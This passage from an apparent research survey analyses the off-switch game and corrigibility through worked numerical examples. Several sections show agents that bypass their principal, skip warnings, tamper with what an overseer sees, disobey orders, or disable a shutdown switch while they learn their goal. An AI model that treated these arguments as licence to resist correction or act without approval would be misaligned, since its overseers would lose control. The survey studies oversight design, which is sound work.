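With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and *β* = 1, the terms are 0.56 and 0.35, so Δ is about 0.21 and the agent should wait. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same principal, the terms are 0.05 and 0.28, so Δ is about −0.23 and the agent should act. Δ also depends a good deal on which decisions the principal gets wrong. In the first case the principal is wrong about 20% of the time, but if those mistakes were equally likely at large and small stakes, Δ would be only about 0.04.

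The driverless car carrying a toddler is an example of the second case. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to preschool, and if something were wrong with its driving, the toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond well.

In the limiting case, the agent is certain what the plan is worth. If it knows that *U* is 1 and the principal allows such plans 99% of the time, waiting is worth 0.99 and acting is worth 1. If it knows that *U* is −1, it can switch itself off and get 0, while waiting risks the principal allowing the plan by mistake. So the agent never gains by waiting, and waiting is optimal only if the principal never errs.

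### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg and colleagues removed the assumptions of Gaussian beliefs and of one particular pattern of error. They showed that the agent's best move depends on just five statistics: the probability that the plan is good, its average payoff if it is good, its average payoff if it is bad, and the probability that the principal chooses correctly in each of those two cases. If *r*₊ is the principal's reliability with good plans and *r*₋ the reliability with bad ones, then

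$$E[\text{wait}]=r_{+}\,G-(1-r_{-})\,L$$

(The theorem as printed has *r*₋ in place of 1 − *r*₋, but the proof has the correct term.) Waiting therefore beats acting when *r*₋*L* > (1 − *r*₊)*G*, that is, when the harm the principal prevents exceeds the benefit the principal blocks by mistake.

This gives a confident agent much more reason to defer to a lax principal than to a cautious one. In the dam example, acting is worth 9.4 to an agent that is 99% sure residents would accept the opening. If the council catches every bad plan but refuses one good plan in ten, waiting is worth only 8.91, so the agent should act alone. If the council never refuses a good plan but misses nine bad ones in ten, waiting is worth 9.45, so the agent should wait. Waiting for a council that approved everything would be worth the same as acting alone, since the agent would open the gates either way.

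Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into standard game theory by treating the human as someone who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive and object that the agent in that model doesn't learn the human's preferences. The first objection doesn't change the arithmetic, because with only two options, a human who chooses wrongly by mistake makes the same choice as one who wants the worse option.

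In one version of the off-switch game, the human first reveals some choices, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better, and the agent uses them to estimate the human's utility before deciding whether to defer. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 slightly unreliable choices, an agent that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, because it had no record of how wrong the estimate might be. Agents that tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and rough methods of tracking it led to much the same decisions as more exact ones.

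### When feedback has a cost

Waiting also uses up the principal's attention and the agent's time. If asking a question lowers the payoff by *c*, the agent should wait only when Δ is greater than *c*. In the Gaussian example with a rational principal, the agent with a standard deviation of 2 should wait only if *c* is below 0.40, and the one with 0.5 only if *c* is below 0.004. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting, so any positive *c* is enough to stop it deferring, even to a principal who never errs, as Benavoli and colleagues prove.

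Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examined three changes to the game, including a penalty for asking the human for feedback. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of games in which a human and an AI system share a utility function that only the human knows. They found that with this penalty, the best agent will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking first. They don't regard this as obviously bad. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be safe but practically useless.

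Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a threshold for when an agent that also has private information should ask the principal. A warehouse robot has discovered that its next grasp would probably topple a rack. For an operator who minds such accidents, the grasp has an expected payoff of −840. If asking lowers the payoff by 100 and the operator will treat the question as a warning, the robot should ask when the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%.

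Skipping a question is a milder failure than disabling the off-switch. Benavoli and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, because in their game an agent that doesn't defer goes ahead with its plan. But Freedman and Gleave note that their agent still values feedback and will shut down if the human tells it to. An agent that skips questions because asking is burdensome has no reason to disable a switch that the principal can use without being asked. It does have a reason if the principal is likely to make harmful mistakes with the switch.

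### More than one round

Freedman and Gleave also let the principal err and let the game run for many rounds. In one example there are 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The agent proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. In a single-round game it would comply, since shutting down is worth 0 and the action is worth −1. With 99 rounds left, it does better to sit out the round, stay on and propose the other action next. It correctly understands that the human disliked the first proposal, but shutting down would give up everything it might achieve in the remaining rounds.

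They found a simple fix, giving the human a third answer that means "not that, but stay on". A human who still says "shut down" is then telling the agent that nothing else it could do would be worthwhile, so the agent has no reason to disobey. But this works only if the human chooses correctly between "shut down" and "stay on", and judging everything an agent might do over 99 rounds is much harder than judging one action.

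Freedman and Gleave expect human error to grow with the length and complexity of the plan. They suggest having the human approve small steps instead, but then the number of questions grows with the number of rounds, and so does the burden of asking them. A commenter on their post doubted that people could safely judge small steps either, giving the deliberately silly example of a person approving the individual bits that an AI system sends over the internet. The person could easily inspect each bit without knowing what the message would do. This objection is strongest when the agent is far more capable than the human.

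### Making the agent less sure on purpose

Because uncertainty makes the agent wait, a designer might try to add more of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a model where a designer programs a robot for customers whose tastes vary. The designer knows roughly how tastes are distributed, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of their own. The designer can keep the robot unsure and increase Δ by programming it to treat these indications as less reliable than they are.

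But the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait and less valuable to the customer. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot that discounts what the customer has told it will propose worse actions, and the customer can veto a poor proposal but can't turn it into a good one. The paper concludes that giving an agent an incentive to accept oversight probably gets harder as its decisions become more complex.

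## When agent and principal each know something the other does not

The off-switch theorem requires a principal who knows at least as much as the agent about the plan's value. The council at the dam doesn't meet that condition, because it knows whose hay is on the meadow but only the agent knows how much water is coming. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* covers this kind of case, in which the agent and the principal each see only part of the state of the world. The agent sometimes does better by not waiting, even though the moves, the common payoff and the perfectly rational principal are the same as in the basic off-switch game.

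### The file-deletion game

A user wants an agent's help to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

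| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The −5 is for modern code crashing the older system. Legacy code on the newer system just fails to delete the files.

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code the agent has. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so she stops the agent. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so she lets the agent run it. Since the code runs only on version 2.0, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

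Suppose the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code, while the user gives the same answers as before. Legacy code then runs on both versions and modern code runs only on 2.0, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, and running everything at once earns only 1/2. So an agent that wants exactly what the user wants will bypass her about half the time, even though she never makes a mistake given what she knows.

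If the agent always waits for approval, every request looks the same to the user. If she has version 1.0, she has to refuse in case the code is modern, so she also refuses legacy code that would have worked. The agent knows that legacy code can do little harm, but it can act on that knowledge only by going ahead without asking.

If the agent and the user could pool what they know, they would run the code only where it works and earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. One word from either would be enough. If the agent could say "legacy" or "modern", it could always wait, and if the user could say "1.0" or "2.0", the agent would never need to wait.

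### When one party knows everything the other knows

A party's information is redundant in this game if it adds nothing about the state to what the other party already knows, like the councillor's garbled memory of the poll. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that the pair loses nothing by having the agent always wait if the agent's information is redundant, or never wait if the principal's is. In both cases, the party that knows everything the other knows about the state can decide alone, even if it doesn't know the full state.

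To see why, suppose the agent sees exactly what the principal sees. The principal could then make any choice that the two could make together, so always waiting would be as good as any other policy for the agent. If the agent instead sees a garbled version of the principal's information, the pair can do equally well but no better, because the principal's decision never depended on what the agent saw. The same argument with the roles swapped covers an agent that knows everything the principal knows.

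The original off-switch game is a special case in which the principal knows her own preferences and everything the agent knows, so the agent's information is redundant and it can always wait for her decision. A far more capable agent will rarely be in that position, because it usually knows things about the world that the principal does not.

If one party can tell the other everything it has seen, it can leave the decision to the other, which is why one word from either side solved the file-deletion problem. In practice, one side's knowledge may be much easier to pass on. The council could tell the agent about the hay in a sentence, but the agent might need hours to explain its flood model, and the council might still not follow it. When both sides want the same thing, this favours having the principal share what it knows and the agent decide. A large lead in reasoning probably strengthens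 the case for this arrangement, because it makes the agent's knowledge harder to explain.

### Why more information can reduce deference

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The best joint payoff never falls when either party gets better information, because that party could always ignore the extra information. The theorem excludes changes that mix the two parties' information, since these could reveal to one party what the other saw. The agent does not always wait more when the principal learns more, or when the agent itself learns less.

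The paper's first counterexample is a variant of the file-deletion game with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the digit is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she stops it. If the digit is 2, she lets the code run. The agent does best by always waiting, which gives an expected payoff of 6/6 = 1.

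Then the user learns the full version number. She can now allow the code on version 1.1, where type B earns 3. But if the agent keeps waiting with both types, she will also allow type A on 1.1, where it loses 2, and refuse it on 1.0, where it would have earned 1. The expected payoff would be 7/6. The agent can raise this to 8/6 by running type A at once and waiting only with type B. The code then runs in every case except type B on version 1.0, which would be disastrous. The pair earns more than it did before the user learned the full version number, and the agent waits half as often.

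Telling the agent less can have the same effect. In another example from the paper, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code and may introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The number of bugs is equally likely to be few, some or many:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

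An agent that can see how many bugs there are should go ahead with the fix when there are many, since the fix then helps everyone, and otherwise wait for approval. When it waits, novices accept the fix and experts refuse it. The expected payoff across all cases is 11/6. If the agent can't tell "some" bugs from "many", it should wait only when there are few. In the other cases, going ahead instead of waiting loses 1 for an expert with some bugs but gains 2 for an expert with many. The expected payoff falls to 10/6, and the agent waits in a third of cases instead of two-thirds. Hiding information from an agent to make it more deferential could therefore make it both less useful and less deferential.

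A limited channel from the agent to the principal can reduce waiting too. Suppose the agent sees which of three jobs has come up, the principal sees which of four conditions holds, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

| | Job X | Job Y | Job Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Condition 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Condition 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Condition 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

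(These are the paper's payoffs, rescaled for equally likely jobs. The 3 would be a 2, but with that number always waiting ties with the policy that is supposed to beat it.)

If the agent cannot say which job has come up, it should always wait. The principal then allows the job only in condition 4, and the expected payoff is 60/12 = 5. Doing job Z without asking would lower this slightly, to 59/12.

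Now suppose the agent can send one of two messages. It should use one for X and the other for Y, because mistakes with those jobs do the most damage. The principal can then answer correctly for both. The agent has no message left for Z, so it does Z without asking, and the payoff rises to 79/12. If it waited with Z as well, it would have to reuse the message for X or Y, and the principal's confusion would lower the payoff to 78/12. With a third message, the agent can name every job, so it goes back to always waiting and the payoff is 83/12. In the paper's general version, X and Y can be arbitrarily rare, so adding one message can make an agent that always waited stop waiting in almost every case.

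*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* offers one explanation for all these cases. Better information lets the pair carry out the plan in a set of states it couldn't pick out before. Depending on the payoffs, this may require the agent to wait more often or less often. In one example, letting the principal send a single bit raises the payoff from 1 to 1.3 and makes the agent wait more often, but if the principal could send everything it knows, the agent would not need to wait at all.

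The examples are small and built to make a point, and the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. It argues that bypassing the principal can still be a problem, even though it is best for the principal by assumption, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what a person cares about. If it does, an agent that bypasses the principal to raise the payoff also bypasses the person who might have noticed the omission.

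### A principal who ignores what the question reveals

When the agent waits only with modern code, the user can infer from the request that the code is modern. A principal who judges the plan only on what she sees herself can miss this sort of clue. The paper also considers such a principal, partly because her behavior is easy to work out, while finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case.

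More information can make the principal worse off. Suppose three conditions are equally likely, as are two kinds of plan. In condition 1, both kinds are worth 1. In condition 2, kind A is worth 2 and kind B is worth −3. In condition 3, both are worth −4. If the principal can tell only whether condition 3 holds, she approves plans in the other two conditions. The agent then submits plans of kind A and drops those of kind B, for an expected payoff of 1/2. If she can see the exact condition, she rejects everything in condition 2 because the average plan there is worth −0.5, overlooking that the agent could have filtered out the bad ones. The payoff falls to 1/3, so the agent would rather she saw less and has a reason to tamper with what she sees.

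Tong models this kind of oversight with a principal who privately knows her values and an agent that privately knows the quality of its plan. If the rack is sound, the warehouse robot's grasp is worth 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = 430 to the operator. If a bracket is about to give way, it is worth 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840. The robot can tell from its sensors which is the case, but the operator can't read them and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she minds accidents this much. If she doesn't, she would want the grasp either way.

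Suppose the robot has detected the hazard, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. An operator who infers nothing from the question expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grasp, so she would let it go ahead. The robot can predict this, so it has no incentive to ask a question that would lower the payoff without changing her decision. It goes ahead without asking and topples the rack.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question works as an alarm. The operator stops the grasp if she minds accidents, and the pair's expected gain over never asking is

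$$0.3\times(0.5\times 840-100)=96$$

The 30% chance of a hazard affects the size of this gain but not the threshold for asking, which stays at about a 12% chance that the operator minds. If the operator ignores what the question reveals, the robot also has no reason to ask unless she already suspects a hazard. She will stop the grasp only if she puts the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Below that level, Tong finds a region of avoidable harm, where the robot knows of the danger and stopping would help, but the robot has no reason to speak.

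The failure can therefore get worse as the agent becomes more reliable. If only 5% of grasps were hazardous, the operator would expect 366.5 from allowing one and be even less inclined to stop it. A question also works as an alarm only if the robot asks selectively. If it asked before every grasp, she would learn nothing from the question and would approve each grasp, losing 100 each time. The robot and operator share the same goals here, so the robot has no motive to raise a false alarm. Parties with different goals would also have to decide whether to believe each other.

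### How repetition can repair the failure

The operator's 30% can change if the same fault persists from one grasp to the next. Tong describes two ways she can learn about the fault.

One way for the operator to learn whether a grasp is hazardous is to watch the result. A hazardous grasp topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time and a sound one never does, so a single accident shows that the grasp is hazardous. But the operator learns this only from the accident that the warning should have prevented.

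With less obvious evidence, learning takes longer. Let *L* be the distance between the operator's starting belief and the 34% threshold, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard. Let *η* be the average amount by which one outcome moves her log-odds when there is a hazard, and *M* the most that one outcome can raise them. The expected number of grasps before she crosses the threshold satisfies

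$$\frac{L}{\eta}\;\le\;E[\tau]\;\le\;\frac{L+M}{\eta}$$

Suppose she starts at 5%, and accidents follow 20% of hazardous grasps and 10% of sound ones. Then *L* is about 2.27, *η* is 0.044 and *M* is 0.69. She would need between 51 and 67 grasps on average before she was ready to intervene.

In another version, the operator responds one round late. She lets the first hazardous grasp go ahead despite the robot's question, but afterwards understands that the robot asks only when there is a hazard. From then on, if she minds accidents, she stops the grasp whenever the robot asks. The first question has no immediate benefit, but it lets later ones prevent hazardous grasps.

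If the pair multiplies payoffs by a discount factor *γ* for each round of delay, asking every time there is a hazard beats never asking when the chance that the operator minds exceeds

$$\frac{100}{840\,\gamma}$$

With *γ* at 0.9 the threshold is about 13%, barely above the 12% for an operator who responds at once. If there is a 50% chance that she minds, a robot facing a lasting hazard gains (0.5 × 0.9 × 840 − 100)/0.1 = 2,780 over the long run. With *γ* at 0.5 the threshold rises to 24%, because the question helps only later and the pair cares less about the future.

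These figures compare constant asking with never asking. Tong doesn't work out the best mixture of asking and letting the operator learn from outcomes. A better robot would also stop asking once it learned that she didn't mind.

### Two models with different assumptions

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) devised the interface that Tong later built on, but they gave neither side private information. Benavoli and colleagues model the off-switch problem as a signalling game in which, unlike in Overman and Bayati's model, the principal has private knowledge of her preferences and makes mistakes.

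| Model | Who has private information | Principal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | Both | Rational | The agent may do best by bypassing the principal |
| Tong | Both | May ignore what a question reveals | The agent withholds warnings that the principal would ignore |
| Overman and Bayati | Neither | Learns when to oversee | Under certain conditions, autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the principal |
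| Benavoli and colleagues | The principal | Makes mistakes | The agent defers to a fallible principal only if it is uncertain what she wants |

In each round of the Oversight Game, an already trained agent proposes an action and chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

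Overman and Bayati assume that the game has a potential, which means that each side's long-run value splits into a shared part and a part that its own policy can't affect:

$$V_{\text{agent}}=W+U_{\text{agent}}(\pi_{\text{human}}),\qquad V_{\text{human}}=W+U_{\text{human}}(\pi_{\text{agent}})$$

Here *W* is the shared part and each *π* is a policy. When the agent switches from asking to playing in some state, its own separate part stays the same, so anything it gains must come from a rise in *W*. The human gets the same rise, plus any change in the human's separate part. That part is assumed never to fall when the agent asks less, so if the agent gains 3 by acting alone, the human gains at least 3.

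The theorem depends heavily on its two conditions. The second fails if the human benefits from being consulted in a way that the shared part doesn't capture, such as by staying in practice. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides identical rewards, but that makes the theorem true almost by definition. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as targets for a designer, who chooses the costs and penalties, and don't claim that the conditions hold naturally.

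They also show that if each side has a private interest worth at most *κ* per round, autonomy that benefits the agent can harm the human by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*). With *κ* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.99, the discount factor in their first experiment, this limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe move in that experiment. So over a long horizon, even small private interests can make the guarantee very weak.

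A further theorem applies when both sides have identical rewards that penalize unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If any safe pair of policies exists, then one such pair uses the least oversight of all the safe pairs, and neither side can reduce that oversight on its own without giving up safety.

In their first experiment, an agent had learned to cross a grid before the researchers put lava in its path. The simulated human could recognise lava but could only pick a safe move at random, so the agent was better at the task. The two learned to avoid the lava completely, and interventions fell from around half of steps to about 28%. In the second experiment, two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human in everyday tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe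 ones. This is good evidence that two learners can coordinate on when to ask, provided their training rewards it. It is much weaker evidence about human overseers, since a language model stood in for the human.

In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the agent estimates how much better its plan is than the status quo from the choices the human reports to it. Let *m* be the mean of that estimate and *s* its standard deviation. The human compares the two options with some random error in each, of standard deviation *σ*. Relative to the status quo, deferring is worth

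$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right)+\frac{s^2}{\tau}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{s^2+2\sigma^2}$$

with *φ* and *Φ* as before. Carrying out the plan is worth *m*. With *m* and *σ* both at 1, an agent with a standard deviation of 2 gets about 1.26 from deferring, so it should defer. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it gets about 0.80, so it should act. If *s* is zero the second term disappears and the agent never gains by deferring, as in the original game. The difference is that the agent's uncertainty now comes from a method of learning preferences that a programmer could actually use.

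Benavoli and colleagues also ask whether the human should send honest messages. Because the agent wants what the human wants, lying can't help a human whose only limitation is being unable to tell similar options apart. But if a random error has reversed one of the human's comparisons, the human may do better in a single interaction by sending a misleading message. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to work better over repeated interactions, but leave the proof for later.

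Their last extension covers options that the human can't rank. If two options are too similar for her to tell apart, she may return both, and the model subtracts a small penalty from the value of deferring. An agent that knows they are that similar should then choose for itself. A human may also have several goals with no common scale, like keeping the dam safe and preserving the meadow. The agent can then rule out an option only if another one dominates it, for example by being better for every goal. If the human is rational and the agent is uncertain what she wants, nothing dominates deferring. But often nothing dominates acting alone either, so the theory doesn't determine which the agent should choose. Benavoli and colleagues expect agents to defer more often in such cases, because several goals are harder to estimate than one, but their simulations cover only a single goal.

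## What happens once the agent has learned all the principal can teach

In the models so far, an agent that shares its principal's goal defers because the principal knows something it doesn't. But a capable agent might learn this without deferring, by watching the principal and asking questions, and would then lose its reason to defer. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes this problem, which Yudkowsky named.

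### Avoid shutdown, learn, then decide

The entry describes a hypothetical AI system with three equally likely hypotheses about its proper goal, where no outcome is good under all three. The system starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that this hypothesis was wrong.

Suppose the agent at the dam thinks the town wants one of three things: a full reservoir against drought, a low one against floods, or a steady level for nesting birds. When it starts filling the reservoir, the council moves to take over the gates, so the agent rules out the first goal and gives each of the other two a probability of 50%. Serving the right goal is worth 100 and serving the wrong one is worth 0. The council knows what the town wants but is worse at running a dam, so the result would be worth 60 if the council ran it.

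| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Keep filling the reservoir | 0 |
| Switch to a low level | 50 |
| Switch to a steady level | 50 |
| Compromise between the two | 50 |
| Let the council take over | 60 |
| Avoid the takeover, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | up to 100 |

Without the last row, the agent would let the council take over. It would do so even if the council were much less competent, as long as there were enough possible goals. If there were a thousand equally likely goals and no policy could serve more than one of them, the agent's best guess would be worth only 0.1.

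The last row removes this reason to defer. If the agent expects to identify the right goal with probability *q*, learning first is worth 100*q*, which beats deferring once *q* is above 60%. The agent only has to foresee that it could learn this, so it has a reason to disable the switch while it is still unsure which goal is right. A larger capability gap makes this worse. If the right goal were worth 1,000 in the agent's hands, even choosing between the two goals by coin toss would be worth 500, compared with 60 for deferring to the council.

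Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, disputed this argument in a short exchange with Yudkowsky, recorded in the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell treats "keep observing" as one more plan in the off-switch game. In his view, unless the agent is already certain how the human will respond, it does best to announce this plan and let the human veto it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with the agent continuing.

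Both arguments seem to be correct, but about different agents. A council that never erred would not give up 100 to get 60, so if it stopped the agent from learning, that would be evidence that the learning was going to end badly. An agent can draw that conclusion only if its hypotheses allow for a bad ending. The agent in the table believes that learning leads to one of two good outcomes, so it can only conclude that the council has made a mistake. The blog post identifies much the same crux, which is whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of what people want, with nobody able to correct it.

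### Uncertainty that the agent can't resolve

Arbital argues that making the right goal impossible to learn, in order to keep the agent deferring, would undermine the agent's reasons for deferring. The agent defers because it thinks people will pursue the right goal, and if they do, their behaviour reveals it. If people's behaviour would instead look the same whichever goal was right, because it serves all of them fairly well, then a more capable agent could probably find something that serves all of them better. If nothing could ever reveal the goal, the agent would just act on the average of the possibilities, as in the standard planning model.

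So what makes an agent cautious is the prospect of learning more, as one contributor argues in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The contributor measures this prospect by

$$E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(b_{t+m}\,\|\,b_t\right)\right]$$

where *b*ₜ is the agent's present probability distribution over goals, *b*ₜ₊ₘ is its distribution *m* steps later, and *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the milder storm, an agent that is 90% sure residents would accept the opening, and can learn nothing more, opens the gates despite its doubt. The contributor adds that the expected gain goes to zero fairly quickly as an agent follows its own policy. In practice an agent would stop even earlier, since, as Yudkowsky says in the exchange with Russell, it has no reason to keep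 looking once information is worth less than the effort of getting it.

### If learning ends at the right goal

Suppose the agent has learned enough to be justifiably 99.9% sure that residents would accept the opening. The town loses only 0.05 by not being asked, but would lose about 2 if the agent had to obey the council, which is right 80% of the time. A participant in the LessWrong discussion accepts that such a system would resist being shut down and describes it as "aligned but not corrigible". Arbital also states that if designers knew how to make learning end reliably at the right goal, they could just build that system and let it improve itself.

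Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that learning can beat obedience. In each round of their model, a human orders a robot to take an action and the robot decides whether to comply. Both want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and safety for a car, and the weights *θ* are the human's preferences. As in the off-switch game, the human errs mostly when little is at stake:

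$$P(\text{order } a)\propto e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(a)/\beta}$$

Here *φ*(*a*) lists the features of action *a*, and *β* measures the human's unreliability as before. The robot infers *θ* from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best.

This works because a history of orders contains more information than the latest order alone. Suppose the same yes-or-no question has come up five times at the dam, and each of the council's orders had an independent 80% chance of being right. An agent that follows the latest order is right 80% of the time, while one that follows the majority of the five is right 94% of the time.

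Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse in expectation than an obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human makes no mistakes. They also simulated the game with ten actions and ten features per action, drawing the features and preferences at random from normal distributions and setting *β* to 2. The learning robot got more reward than an obedient one, and its lead grew towards the maximum possible. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed an order only when that order was the best action. With a more error-prone human, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more by disobeying.

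Even an agent that knows the right goal can make mistakes in pursuing it, and the principal may catch some of them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) therefore calls an agent's objective "settled" only if the agent thinks an override would neither tell it anything about its goal nor correct its errors. A settled agent with a good plan loses from any chance of being stopped, like the agent in the off-switch game that is certain what its plan is worth. But suppose the agent at the dam knows that it will misjudge the strength of the gates in 3% of storms, losing 50 each time, and that the council's engineer would catch half of these errors. The veto then saves an average of 0.75 per storm, and the agent should keep it unless wrongful stops lose more than that.

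Russell also considers an agent whose learning ends close to the right goal. A person who gets 99.9% of the utility that a perfectly informed agent would have delivered is probably still far better off than they would be alone. Yudkowsky replies that any learning rule people know how to write down will end far from human values, and that maximising the learned goal would destroy everything people care about. Russell's 0.1% is lost utility, though, and a small difference in the program can lead to a very large loss.

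### If the truth is missing from the hypotheses

In a standard example from the corrigibility literature, an agent wants to make people happy and has narrowed its hypotheses about what makes them happiest to a certain opiate or a certain stimulant. It gives people the opiate and they resist, so it switches to the stimulant. It also resists being turned off, because under both hypotheses people are better off if it keeps drugging them.

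A numerical example shows why the protests don't persuade the agent. Suppose it starts by giving each drug a 50% chance of being the right one, and believes that people resist the wrong drug 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. When they resist the opiate, its probability for the stimulant rises to 90%. When they resist the stimulant too, both probabilities return to 50%. However often people refuse both drugs, the two probabilities still add up to 1, and the agent attributes the refusals to human error.

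An agent that had started with even a 1% probability that people want neither drug would behave very differently. If it expected such people to resist each drug 90% of the time, one refusal of each would raise that probability to 8%, a second pair to 45%, and a third to 88%. If the starting probability is zero, no number of refusals can raise it.

The agent can also consider the right possibilities but draw the wrong conclusions from them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the robot calculates 2 + 52*θ* instead. With the wrong sign, the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that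 action whatever the human says.

In 5% of cases, the robot has this fault and *θ* is 1, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05, so the human would do better not to use the robot. Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. Teaching it more about *θ* doesn't help either, because if the human convinces it that *θ* is 1, it calculates that the disastrous action is worth 54.

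Carey then supposes that the robot always shuts down when told to, whatever it believes. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot earns 1, a faulty one earns 0, and the expected payoff is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can bypass the point where the human can stop it, it does, and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down as well. Compensating the robot for exactly what it expects to lose works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it even slightly better off.

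The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to Carey's robot because it assumes that the agent has the correct beliefs given its evidence. Milli and colleagues also looked at what happens when the robot's model is wrong, and found that some errors matter much more than others:

| Error in the robot's model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of how often the human errs | None, if the robot uses the preferences that best fit the orders and ignores its prior beliefs |
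| Irrelevant features included | The robot obeys more than it would with the true model and still does better than an obedient one |
| Relevant features missing | The robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than an obedient one |

The dangerous case is when the agent can't represent the reason for some orders. If the agent at the dam had no concept of nesting birds, it would see the council's requests for a steady water level as random mistakes and learn to overrule them. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

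They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether the preferences that best fit that order alone would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. The robot should almost always pass this check, unless no preferences it can represent would make the order the best choice. If it fails too often, it obeys from then on. In simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

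Carey describes an error that this test would miss. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it means to do either. The human keeps choosing the good action, and the robot predicts this with apparently perfect accuracy and passes the test. It then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot ignores every instruction to do so.

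An agent that considers the true goal possible can still pursue the wrong one if it misreads the evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that people place blocks as if they were working alone. If it gives the right shape a probability of *b*, seeing a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Starting from 25%, the probability reaches only 40%, so the robot puts the last block in the wrong place. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will finish that shape whatever the person does.

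Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the placement as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other shape and knew how the robot would respond would choose the move that made this clear, so the robot can infer the right shape from one block. Earlier researchers worried that this kind of inference fails if people aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it at least makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

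### Whether endless deference is a fair demand

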